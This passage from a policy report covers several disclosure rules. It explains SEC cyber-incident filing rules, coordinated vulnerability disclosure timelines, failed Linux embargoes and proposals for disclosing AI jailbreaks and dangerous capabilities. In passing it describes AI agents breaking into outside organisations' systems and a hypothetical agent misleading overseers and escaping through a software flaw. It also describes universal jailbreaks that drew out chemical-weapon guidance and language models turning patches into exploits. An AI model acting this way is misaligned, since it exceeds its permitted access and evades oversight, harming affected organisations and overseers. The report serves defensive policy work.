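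The April letter doesn't identify an attack that resulted from an Item 1.05 filing. The harm the groups do document is extortion. In one case, a ransomware gang reported its victim to the SEC to pressure it to pay. Erez Liebermann, a former SEC enforcement official who now defends companies at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, adds that a filing can strengthen an attacker's position in ransom talks by confirming that the damage is material. That is a real drawback, but a prompt filing also removes one of the gang's threats, because a gang can threaten to expose only a company that has stayed silent.

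Repeal is possible, but the SEC has not proposed it. On January 13, 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins announced a review of Regulation S-K, the main rules on the content of company filings, and the SEC took comments until April 13, according to Jones Day's *SEC Chairman Atkins Signals Regulation S-K Overhaul* (2026). Atkins had already expressed doubts about Item 1.05. In December 2025, Covington predicted in *Preparing for the 2026 Reporting Season in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* (2025) that SEC staff would pay less attention to the item or that the SEC would revise it. Commissioner Hester Peirce, who voted against the rule in 2023, now belongs to the majority.

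So far, however, the SEC has prioritised other subjects. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026), its spring proposals concerned half-yearly reporting, lighter duties for some companies, share offerings and the repeal of climate disclosure rules. In November it turned to executive pay, and the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list Item 106 among the provisions to amend. Companies must still comply with Item 1.05, though a sceptical SEC could weaken it considerably just by not enforcing it.

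### What companies report about AI

AI failures have no equivalent of Item 1.05. To see what companies report without one, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, collected 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K filings by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. They extracted enough text from 7,440 to classify their tone with GPT-5 nano, a small language model. The model labelled 4,952 (66.6 percent) positive, 1,367 (18.4 percent) negative and 1,121 (15.1 percent) neutral.

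Most of the filings concerned business deals, financial results and other commercial news, and few mentioned safety. The largest technology companies made few of the filings. Amazon made 14, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet 9.

These numbers show that companies mainly use the form to announce good news about AI, but not how much bad news they withhold, because Strauss and colleagues had no separate list of material AI failures to compare with the filings. A company that signed ten deals and had no serious failures would make the same filings as one that signed ten deals and hid its failures. The annual reports that Strauss and colleagues discuss are perhaps better evidence of a problem. In 2024, 56 percent of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk factor, but research on these reports found that even companies that discussed AI-specific risks did so in superficial boilerplate.

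Strauss and colleagues propose a new Form 8-K item for AI incidents, modelled on Item 1.05. A company would have to report any AI failure that materially affected its operations, customers, compliance or finances. Their examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts service, and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. They also want SEC guidance on which AI incidents are material, an annual section on how each company manages AI, and stronger enforcement against misleading claims.

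The proposed item would cover some failures that Item 1.05 misses, such as a model mispricing loans without endangering any computer system. But Strauss and colleagues deliberately base the duty on business impact instead of "abstract" capabilities. If a developer found in testing that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and fixed the problem cheaply before release, it would have nothing to report. The proposal also has little chance for now. According to SIFMA, Atkins has declined to require specific disclosures about AI risks because the existing rules already cover material information.

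### What Anthropic must disclose now that it is listed

The table applies Item 1.05 to events that could happen at Anthropic or another listed developer. The SEC has not ruled on most of these situations, so the answers are interpretations of the rule's wording.

| Event | Does it fit the definition? | Is it material? |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights of the developer's best model | Yes | Almost certainly |
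| A mistake exposes customers' conversations | Yes | Depends on how many and how sensitive they are |
| An agent takes control of the developer's internal software | Yes | Probably not, if the developer quickly regains control |
| An agent breaks into another company's servers | Probably not, unless it also endangers the developer's own systems | Possibly, because of lawsuits or lost customers |
| A user gets past a model's safeguards | Doubtful | Rarely |
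| A test shows that a model could help make a biological weapon | No | Possibly, if the developer can't sell the model |

Securities law is stricter about stolen weights than the state AI laws, which don't require a developer to report the theft until someone is hurt. The SEC explains that a company whose intellectual property is stolen may be able to foresee harm, and so find the theft material, before it loses any money. Anthropic would then have to disclose the theft publicly within four business days, unless the Attorney General approved a delay.

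Item 1.05 leaves a large gap when a developer's own agents break into other organisations' systems, because it concerns danger to the reporting company's systems and information. When Anthropic's models entered three outside organisations' systems, the danger was mainly to those organisations. If one of them had been listed, it would have had to consider filing a report, while Anthropic probably would not, even if it had been listed at the time. The duty therefore falls on the company that knows less about what happened. Hugging Face was the less informed company in July.

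Anthropic could still report such a break-in voluntarily under Item 8.01. It must also correct or complete its other statements to investors if omitting the break-in would make them materially misleading. For instance, a warning that its models "may" enter outside systems could mislead investors if the models had already done so and the company had not disclosed it.

Some dangers are grave for the public but small for investors, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a flaw in a model creates a 1-in-100,000 chance of an accident that would kill a million people and bankrupt Anthropic. The expected number of deaths is ten. Anthropic's offering valued it at $1.5 trillion, so the expected loss to shareholders is at most $15 million, or 0.001 percent of the company's value. A regulator should want to know about the flaw, but an investor could reasonably ignore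 it. If the accident would kill ten million people instead, expected deaths rise to a hundred, while the shareholders' expected loss stays the same.

The SEC notes that a theft of information can be material because it harms individuals or customers, even when the financial figures look small. But that harm counts only if it affects the company, for example by damaging its reputation. A danger that nobody outside the company knows about may not have damaged its reputation yet.

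These reporting duties don't apply to a private company such as OpenAI, although the rules against securities fraud do. Strauss and colleagues explain that companies once had to register with the SEC when they reached 500 shareholders of record. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised this threshold to 2,000, or 500 who don't qualify as wealthy or expert investors. A fund that pools many people's money for one investment can count as a single shareholder, and employees paid in shares don't count. Strauss and colleagues would count the investors behind such funds and require companies to register after raising a certain amount privately, such as $1 billion.

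An incident at a private developer can become public through its listed customers, because Item 1.05 also covers outside systems a company uses. If OpenAI exposed a listed bank's data, the bank would have to decide whether this was material to its own investors. But each customer considers only its own losses, so a failure at OpenAI could do modest damage to a hundred listed companies without any of them having to report it.

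## How does computer security decide when a flaw becomes public?

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw usually decides when the public learns the details. Most flaws have no official timetable, whereas listed companies get four business days to report cybersecurity incidents. Researchers and software companies developed coordinated disclosure over decades. They assumed that a flaw one person had found would probably stay unknown to others for some months, but AI made that assumption doubtful in 2026.

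### One flaw from discovery to publication

On March 23, 2026, the security firm Theori reported a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Theori found the flaw, which it named Copy Fail, in a one-hour scan with its own AI tools. Copy Fail lets someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it.

UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* gives the dates for one flaw in the Linux kernel. The kernel's developers, who are the maker in this case, added a fix to their public source code on April 1. Theori published the flaw on April 29, 37 days after reporting it. But most people get Linux from distributors such as Red Hat and Canonical, which build complete systems around the kernel and have to add each fix to their own versions. Then whoever runs the machine has to install the update.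 On April 29, four weeks after the fix, Copy Fail still affected most Linux distributions released since 2017. A working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, was public within a day. Iranian attackers were using the flaw within days, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

Theori controlled when the flaw was published, but the kernel's developers controlled when it was fixed, and they arguably revealed much of it by making the fix public. Project Zero (2019), Google's team of flaw-hunters, regards a public source-code fix as usually equivalent to disclosure, even if it isn't labelled as a security fix, because attackers study fixes to find the flaws they repair.

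The distributors had very little control. Someone who finds a flaw can warn them before publication through a private mailing list, linux-distros, but Theori seems not to have done so. The kernel's security team doesn't warn them either. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, wrote that the team has worked this way almost since it started in 2005, except for a period many years ago when it tried working with the list.

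Alexander (2026) quotes a message from Qualys, another security firm, which had found the list useful because distributors tested its fixes and prepared updates in advance. Qualys had nevertheless decided to stop using it for kernel flaws, because the list and the kernel team have such different policies that coordinating with both had become too difficult. Alexander didn't blame Qualys but thought a carefully timed warning to distributors could still work well. It probably would have worked for Copy Fail, because the fix already existed and even a few days' warning might have let distributors release their updates on the day Theori published.

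### Who sets the date

Sometimes the maker of the flawed product decides. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) explains that most bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay people for reporting flaws, let the company choose whether and when to publish. This keeps the finder from alerting attackers before there is a fix, but it also lets a company keep a flaw secret indefinitely instead of fixing it. Google's researchers followed makers' timetables for over a decade before Project Zero existed, and Project Zero recalls that many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed.

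Some people who found flaws grew frustrated with silent companies and adopted full disclosure, which means publishing everything about a flaw at once, often without telling the maker first. Users can then protect themselves immediately, for instance by switching off the faulty software, and the maker has a strong reason to fix it quickly, but attackers get the details on the same day.

Most of the industry has settled on a compromise in which the finder tells the maker privately and sets a deadline. If the maker misses it, the finder publishes anyway. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, allows 45 days by default and sometimes longer. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, allows 120. Project Zero's 90 days became the usual figure. (Its staff reserve the name "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for the older arrangement in which the maker sets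 the date, but most people now use it for deadlines too.)

These deadlines start when the finder reports the flaw, not when the finder discovers it. Google's policy is to notify makers immediately, but a finder that delays its report doesn't miss any deadline. OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the Medicare portal's flaw, and none of those days would have counted toward a 45-day or 90-day deadline.

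### Project Zero's timetable

From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero followed a policy it called "90+30". A maker had 90 days to release a fix. If it met that deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix came out, so that users had time to install it. If the maker was going to miss the deadline but committed to releasing a fix within the next 14 days, Project Zero could grant it those extra days and then published on day 120 at the latest. If there was no fix by day 90 and no extension, Project Zero published that day.

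On November 13, 2026, Project Zero dropped both the grace period and the 30 days for installation. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) calls the new policy "Full X" because Project Zero publishes a flaw X days after reporting it to the maker, whatever the maker has done by then. X is now 90 and will fall to 60 on February 2, 2027, and to 30 on January 3, 2028.

Suppose Project Zero reported a flaw on January 6, 2026. The table shows when it would publish the details under the old policy, which was then in force, and under two stages of the new one.

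| When the maker releases a fix | 90+30 | Full 90 | Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 60 (March 7) | April 6, 30 days after the fix | April 6, 30 days after the fix | February 5, 30 days before the fix |
| Day 100 (April 16), with a grace period | May 6, 20 days after the fix | April 6, 10 days before the fix | February 5, 70 days before the fix |
| Day 100 (April 16), without a grace period | April 6, 10 days before the fix | April 6, 10 days before the fix | February 5, 70 days before the fix |
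| Never | April 6 | April 6 | February 5 |

The new policy is stricter for slow makers, but it benefits fast ones by giving their users more time to install a fix. If a maker released a fix on day 20, the details would be published on day 50 under the old policy and on day 90 under Full 90, so users would have 70 days to install it instead of 30.

If attackers are already using a flaw, Google gives the maker only seven days, because more devices are compromised each day the flaw stays secret and unfixed. Google acknowledges that this may be too short to produce a fix, but considers it long enough for the maker to publish advice, such as temporarily disabling a service or restricting access to it. In *Escaping the Doom Loop*, Google also commits to saying publicly when it has evidence that someone has exploited a flaw in one of its products.

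Project Zero has granted exceptions on only five occasions in 12 years, and it records each one publicly, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The longest extension went to Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, which Project Zero kept private for 216 days. Makers can't patch a chip they have already sold as easily as a program, so many companies had to make changes at once to address those flaws.

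### Whether deadlines caused the fixes

By July 29, 2025, Project Zero had counted 2,131 flaws subject to the 90-day deadline. It had published 95 of them without a fix being available, and it reports that makers fixed the other 95.5 percent "under deadline", which includes fixes made during a 14-day grace period after the deadline. Project Zero introduced the grace period in February 2015. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 during the grace period. The remaining 60 became public without a fix.

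These figures show that makers can usually meet such a deadline, but not how many of the flaws they would have fixed within 90 days anyway. To find out, we would need to know how quickly the same companies fixed similar flaws reported without a deadline. As evidence that deadlines have an effect, Project Zero reports that one maker responded 40 percent faster over a seven-year period and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The companies may have improved in those years for other reasons, such as more attacks and bigger security teams.

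Subtracting the later flaws from Project Zero's totals leaves 204 from before the grace period, 35 of which became public without a fix. So makers met the 90-day deadline for about 83 percent of the earlier flaws and about 85 percent of the later ones. Most of the drop in flaws published without a fix therefore seems to come from the extra 14 days, not from makers getting faster. The comparison is rough, because Project Zero examined different products in the two periods and a maker that expects two spare weeks may plan to use them. But it suggests that without a grace period, considerably more flaws will become public before they are fixed unless makers speed up.

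Fixing one flaw faster can also delay the fix for another. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers have put its reports ahead of reports that had no deadline. If a company delayed repairing a worse flaw to do so, its users may have been less safe, even though Project Zero's figures would improve. Project Zero responds that more finders should set deadlines, so that makers have to rank flaws by their impact again. That might work for a company that can hire more engineers, but a small team with a deadline for every flaw would still have to delay some fixes.

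The deadlines probably sped up repairs, given how slowly makers moved when they chose the date themselves, but the size of the effect is unclear.

### Announcing that a flaw exists

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it. The notice names the maker and the product and gives the report date and the deadline. According to Willis, who introduced the trial, Project Zero withholds technical details, example code and anything else it believes would materially help someone find the flaw.

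The notices are mainly for companies further down the supply chain. A chip company may fix a flaw in its driver, but the fix doesn't protect phone users until the phone manufacturer includes it in an update. A manufacturer that knows about the report can ask the chip company for the fix. Willis also hoped the public could track how long each fix takes to reach a user's device.

The second aim has gone less well. On November 3, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the page where the team posts the notices, listed 57 closed reports from 2026. Only 11 of those listings included the date on which the first known user device was protected. For the rest, the public knows when the maker fixed the flaw but not when the fix first reached a user.

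The page does show missed deadlines, including Google's own. On November 3, six flaws were overdue, one in Samsung software and five in Google's Android and Pixel products. Project Zero had reported the two oldest 231 days earlier. Someone choosing a phone could find this useful without knowing how the flaws work.

Willis argued that the notices would not help attackers, because everyone knows that complex software has flaws. This is convincing for a single notice, but less so for a long list. On November 3, the page listed 44 flaws whose deadlines had not yet passed, and 25 of them were in Apple's image codecs, the code that reads picture files. An attacker could reasonably conclude that this code was worth searching, and the search would take fairly little effort with an AI model. Project Zero could reduce this risk by naming only the maker and a broader product category, but a phone manufacturer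 might then not realise that it uses the faulty code.

### Where governments come in

Governments usually have no say in when someone who finds a flaw publishes it, but some require manufacturers to report flaws to them. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents affecting their products. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers have 24 hours after learning of a problem to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller account. They must file a final report on a flaw within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, and on an incident within a month. Manufacturers send all these reports through a single platform. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that organisations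 that look after open-source software can use the platform too.

Article 14 of the Act also requires manufacturers to tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. The American state AI laws have no such requirement.

The national cyber response team that receives a report normally passes it on to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available. In exceptional circumstances, it may delay this on cybersecurity grounds for as long as strictly necessary. One example in the Act is a flaw that is still in coordinated disclosure. A further EU measure sets out how authorities may use this power. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, an unofficial guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, explains that they need it because the reports add up to a continuously updated register of the most dangerous unfixed flaws in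 Europe, which would be extremely valuable to anyone who stole it.

Since September 2021, China has gone further by requiring makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them, whether or not anyone is exploiting them. The worry is that a government that also hacks foreign computers could use a flaw before the manufacturer can fix it. Europe's narrower rule reduces this danger because it applies to flaws that are already being exploited, which at least one attacker must know about. Some danger remains because a flaw known to one criminal gang may be new to an intelligence service.

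The same worry applies to AI incidents in the United States. The federal guidance of October 2026 invites developers to share them with the National Security Agency, which protects American government systems but also breaks into foreign ones. A report that an agent misled its overseers is of little use for hacking. But if it also describes an unknown software flaw that the agent used to escape, the developer would do better to tell the software's maker before the agency, or at least at the same time.

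### Embargoes that failed in 2026

A week after Theori published Copy Fail, an embargo (an agreed period of secrecy) on a similar Linux flaw ended early. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had reported the flaw, Dirty Frag, to the kernel's maintainers on April 30, and had agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that it was due to last until May 12. Someone else published an exploit on May 7, within hours of the agreement and before any distributor had an update ready. At the maintainers' request, Kim then released a full account the same day, according to The Record. Microsoft confirmed within 24 hours that attackers were using the flaw.

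Once the exploit was public, Kim had little reason to wait, because attackers had the information and defenders needed an explanation. A similar rule lets Project Zero publish once someone else has revealed the details.

The Decoder and iTnews both attribute the collapse to other people independently discovering the same kind of flaw. *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026) gives a different explanation for at least one of the exploits that circulated that day. SiCk, a pseudonymous researcher, had no contact with anyone in the embargo and didn't know about the May 12 date. A kernel developer had already put a fix in public source code, and another researcher had publicly compared it with Copy Fail. SiCk read the fix, worked out which flaw it repaired and wrote an exploit.

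If SiCk's account is right, nobody had to leak the secret or rediscover the flaw to produce that exploit. The embargo covered Kim's description of the flaw, but the fix was public. A shorter embargo would have helped only if it had ended before the fix appeared. Keeping the fix private until distributors were ready would have been better, though this is hard for a project developed in public. However, SiCk's account covers only one exploit, and The Record could not establish who had broken the embargo.

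Reading fixes in this way used to take experienced people days. The Decoder describes an experiment by Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, who compared the source code of React, a widely used tool for building websites, before and after a set of security fixes. With a language model's help, Anand had a working exploit in 30 minutes. Anand also reported a flaw in an online shop that let people get items for free, and learned that ten others had reported it within six weeks. Anand asks how many more people found the flaw without reporting it.

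These are two anecdotes, and a flaw that lets people take goods for free may be unusually likely to attract attention. But the organisations that find the most flaws have noticed the same trend. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different finders increasingly discover the same flaws, but gives no figures.

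### Anthropic's timetable for flaws found by Claude

Anthropic uses its Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for flaws. By November 2, 2026, it had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, which had fixed 629 of them, or about 12 percent, according to Anthropic's dashboard. This rate can't be compared with Project Zero's 95.5 percent because many of Anthropic's deadlines had not passed yet. Also, 3,225 of the findings went to the projects without independent review, so some may not be real flaws.

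The dashboard also shows a delay before any deadline starts. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only 1,862 had reached the projects by that route. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report them all. Some of the rest may duplicate flaws that others have already reported, but Anthropic probably knows about thousands of real flaws that the people who could fix them have not heard of.

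When Anthropic adds a finding to its ledger, it publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets outsiders check later that Anthropic has not altered the details. After Anthropic reports the flaw, the entry also shows how severe it is. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure period ends. The ledger gives attackers less information than Project Zero's notices do, but it doesn't help a company find out whether software it depends on has an unfixed flaw.

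Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* currently gives projects 90 days to fix a flaw. From January 1, 2027, they will have 30 days for a high-severity or critical flaw and 45 days for any other. A project that is making progress may get another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days, which may be extended by seven more. If a project doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will try to involve an outside coordinator. Before sending a project a large number of reports, Anthropic will try to agree on a pace the project can sustain.

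Anthropic has not always kept to its deadlines. Within three weeks of the dashboard's launch, the security company VulnCheck noticed that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline unpublished. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high-severity and critical flaws were still overdue, and gave the projects 30 more days. The extension may well have been kind to overworked volunteers, but a deadline puts pressure on a maker only if the maker expects the finder to keep it. This is presumably why Project Zero publicly records its exceptions.

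Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether to delay publishing technical details once a flaw is fixed. Anthropic usually waits 30 days before publishing them in full, so that users can install the fix. Silvanovich thinks this wait creates "a false sense of secrecy", because attackers with AI can work out the details from the fix almost at once. For widely used software, Silvanovich is probably right, since somebody will examine every change to it. But Anthropic also reports flaws in many smaller projects, where a fix may go unnoticed for weeks and the wait is more likely to help.

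### Shorter embargoes or more time for repairs

The argument for shorter embargoes is that secrecy no longer protects users for long. If attackers are likely to find a flaw within weeks, a maker that takes 90 days to fix it leaves its users unknowingly exposed for much of that time. Jeremy Stanley, an open-source developer, was tempted to go further and assume that anyone could easily find a flaw that had been found with a language model, which would make an embargo pointless. Stanley also worried that AI companies might train their models on what people type while working on a secret flaw, and so help other users find it.

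In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Dahlman (2026) replied that the linux-distros list allows embargoes of at most 14 days, much less time than it takes to train a new model. More importantly, Dahlman thinks it matters how the flaw was found. Attackers can probably find a flaw that a small, free model can find on a home computer, but fewer people could repeat a search on which Anthropic spent tens of thousands of dollars in computation.

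Dahlman's other objection is that AI has made flaws much easier to find without making them equally easy to repair. Publishing a flaw early interrupts maintainers without reducing their work, and if every report is an emergency, they fix fewer flaws overall. Makers raised similar concerns with Project Zero. They might have to fix a minor flaw that has a short deadline before a serious one that doesn't, or they might conclude that they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. That is why Silvanovich is shortening the period in stages.

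The value of keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how likely attackers are to find it themselves. Suppose they have a 5 percent chance of finding it in any 30-day period. Over 90 days, their chance is about 14 percent (1 − 0.95³). Publishing the flaw on day 30 without a fix would give it to every attacker to avoid a fairly small risk. If AI raises the 30-day chance to 40 percent, the 90-day chance becomes 78 percent (1 − 0.6³), and secrecy protects users much less. But publishing on day 30 still raises the chance to 100 percent. The warning helps people who can switch the software off or restrict access to it, but everyone else benefits only if the shorter deadline makes the fix arrive sooner.

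Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unfixed flaws made little difference to attackers, because turning one of its reports into a reliable attack took a lot of skilled work. AI has weakened that argument too, so the same models that make a long embargo riskier also make publishing before a fix more dangerous.

Of the 57 closed reports from 2026, makers closed 36 within 60 days and only 19 within 30. If makers don't get faster, two thirds of such flaws will become public before they are fixed once the 2028 deadline applies. Makers will probably speed up somewhat, since they had no strong reason to finish early while they had 90 days. But the 57 reports leave out flaws that makers had still not fixed, so the figures somewhat overstate how fast makers are.

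A maker's size doesn't seem to determine how quickly it fixes flaws. FreeType, an open-source project that makes software for displaying fonts, closed each of its four reports within four days, while Samsung took between 36 and 94 days to close each of its ten. But many other products include FreeType's code, and Project Zero doesn't know when the fixes reached users of any of them. FreeType also had only four reports, and a volunteer project that receives dozens from Anthropic might be slower.

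Some flaws will take longer to fix, whatever the deadline. Anthropic expects to negotiate separate timetables for flaws in critical infrastructure and for flaws that require changing a technical standard. Hospitals and factories also use old products that their makers no longer support. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises an article by Melissa Hathaway, who wants governments and companies to coordinate large-scale patching and invest in automated repair. That would help more than changing the length of the embargo, because it would address the shortage of repairs directly.

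Until then, finders could base deadlines on how easy a flaw is to find. Silvanovich rejects using severity because it affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to discover it. By that reasoning, Dahlman's distinction between cheap and expensive searches is a better guide. A flaw that a free model can find on a home computer should have a very short embargo, while one that took an expensive search with an unreleased model could have a longer one. The reason for the extra time would not last, though, because a search that needs the best model this spring may need only a free one by next year.

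## Can a dangerous capability or a jailbreak be disclosed like a software flaw?

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the finder of a software flaw doesn't work for the product's maker, so the maker can't easily stop the finder from publishing. It also assumes that the maker can fix the flaw, that the fix can reach users, and that attackers gain little from the details once users have installed it. Software flaws often don't fully meet these assumptions (Copy Fail still affected most Linux distributions four weeks after its fix), but they come close enough for deadlines to be useful.

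Researchers now want to apply the disclosure practice used for software flaws to dangerous capabilities and to jailbreaks, the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks work on several developers' models, which makes them harder to handle.

| Assumption | Dangerous capability | Jailbreak | Flaw shared by several developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finder is independent | Seldom; the developer usually finds it first | Often | Often |
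| The maker can fix it | Only in its own model, perhaps at the cost of useful abilities | Usually, but similar jailbreaks may still work | Each developer can fix only its own model |
| The fix reaches users | Only while the developer controls the model | At once if the model runs on the developer's servers; not if people have downloaded it | Only where the developer has heard of the flaw |
| The details then lose their danger | Not until defenders elsewhere have prepared | Mostly, though the model's harmful answers may stay dangerous | Only after the last developer has fixed it |

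Disclosure deadlines depend on the finder being independent of the maker. Project Zero can enforce a deadline because it can publish without the maker's consent. When a developer discovers a dangerous capability in its own model, nobody outside the company knows there is anything to publish.

### Jailbreaks

Jailbreaks fit the analogy with software flaws best. Most leading models run on their developers' servers, so when a developer improves the safeguards, every user gets the improvement immediately, without waiting for a distributor or installing anything.

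Google doesn't accept jailbreaks through its flaw-reporting programme, on the grounds that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. But they also cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Google is probably right that no single fix will solve the problem, but that is a poor reason to turn away a report of a jailbreak that works today.

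Some reports get no substantive answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a universal jailbreak with evidence that it had produced guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is part of the reason.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars disclosure of "even resolved" jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's covers all findings and communications. An embargo on a software flaw ends with a fix or a deadline, but the embargo on these jailbreaks ends only when the company agrees. It also isn't clear whether a researcher may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

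Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, has much looser terms. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after settling the timing with Anthropic, though the company doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the US government had cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly over a cyber jailbreak. A better reason to treat the two subjects differently is that software makers can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, whereas instructions for a weapon stay dangerous after the developer has fixed the jailbreak.

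That reason justifies keeping the model's answers secret, but not hiding the fact that the jailbreak existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this division. Confidentiality agreements would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers about the jailbreak.

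Developers also grade the severity of reports themselves, often against criteria that researchers can't see, and a company that promotes its safeguards has a reason to grade them low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published criteria and, ideally, appeals to an independent expert. A developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and public statistics would include the number of such decisions.

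Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and has drafted one for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Quartz (2026) lists its four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds, how broadly it adds it, how easily it could be turned into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The draft measures added capability against what is already widely available. IT Brief New Zealand reports Anthropic's example of a flaw that would have been very valuable to attackers before it became public. A jailbroken model that finds it now adds no capability, because ordinary scanners and other models can find it too.

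Grading a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers already have helps in deciding when an old report has become harmless enough to publish. But these grades can understate the danger. If several developers' models can all help with an attack, each new jailbreak adds little, so every report could get a low grade while the total danger rises.

### Flaws that several developers share

A jailbreak that works on five developers' models stays dangerous until all five have fixed it. If the finder tells only one of them and publishes after that company's fix, the other four are exposed.

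*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Researchers who want to warn everyone have to fill in a separate form for each recipient, and the forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the systems accept anonymous reports, and only two include a question about whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said they need to know this to decide which reports are urgent.

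Longpre and colleagues responded by building a shared form, also called FLARE-AI. It covers flaws, meaning anything that lets an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not it has hurt anyone or involves an attacker. This scope draws on a 2025 paper on third-party flaw reports by Longpre and other co-authors. A reporter answers at least six questions and can then send one report to several developers, government agencies and public databases. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy. If the report concerns child sexual abuse material, the form directs the reporter to the authorities instead, because possessing the evidence may itself be a crime, a problem that software flaws rarely pose.

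Longpre and colleagues developed the form with feedback from 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tried it on real flaws they had found. The team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. It solves the problem of delivering reports but does not settle who decides when a shared flaw becomes public.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, the coordination centre for software flaws. It would grade each jailbreak and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, the clearinghouse would help the researcher publish and would pay them a reward funded by the developers. It would also publish how long each developer took to fix its models.

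The proposed embargo would allow a reasonable time for a fix, but its length isn't specified. It needs a firm deadline, or the slowest developer could delay publication indefinitely. A clearinghouse would also have to protect its files well, because a collection of working jailbreaks for every leading model would be an obvious target for theft.

Developers already have a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has brokered an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use this channel, which would show whether a separate clearinghouse is needed for developers' reports as well as those from outsiders.

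### Capabilities that have no patch

A dangerous capability may come from a model's useful abilities rather than from a mistake. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview is very good at breaking into computer systems because it is good at programming and reasoning. Removing its ability to break into systems could damage the programming and reasoning abilities that customers pay for.

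A developer can instead refuse to release the model, restrict who uses it or add safeguards. These measures work only while the developer controls every copy. If someone steals the weights, they can run the model without the safeguards. If the developer has published the weights, it can stop offering them for download but can't recall the copies people already have. Restricting one model also doesn't prevent a competitor from building another with the same ability.

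The lasting fix therefore often has to come from someone other than the developer. Software makers have to repair the flaws that a model like Mythos could find. If an AI tool for designing biological material makes it easier to order something dangerous undetected, DNA suppliers have to improve how they screen orders. Neither group can start until it knows about the capability, and the developer may have no existing relationship with most of these companies.

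### The 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure of capabilities

O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, designed a process for getting this information to the people who can act on it. "Dual-use" here means that a capability poses a serious risk to public safety or security but may also help defenders. They interviewed 66 experts from governments, AI companies, academia and other organisations, and arrived at the following steps:

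1. A finder discovers the capability. This could be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, preferably an office in the US government. Reporting would be compulsory for developers of the most advanced models and voluntary for others.
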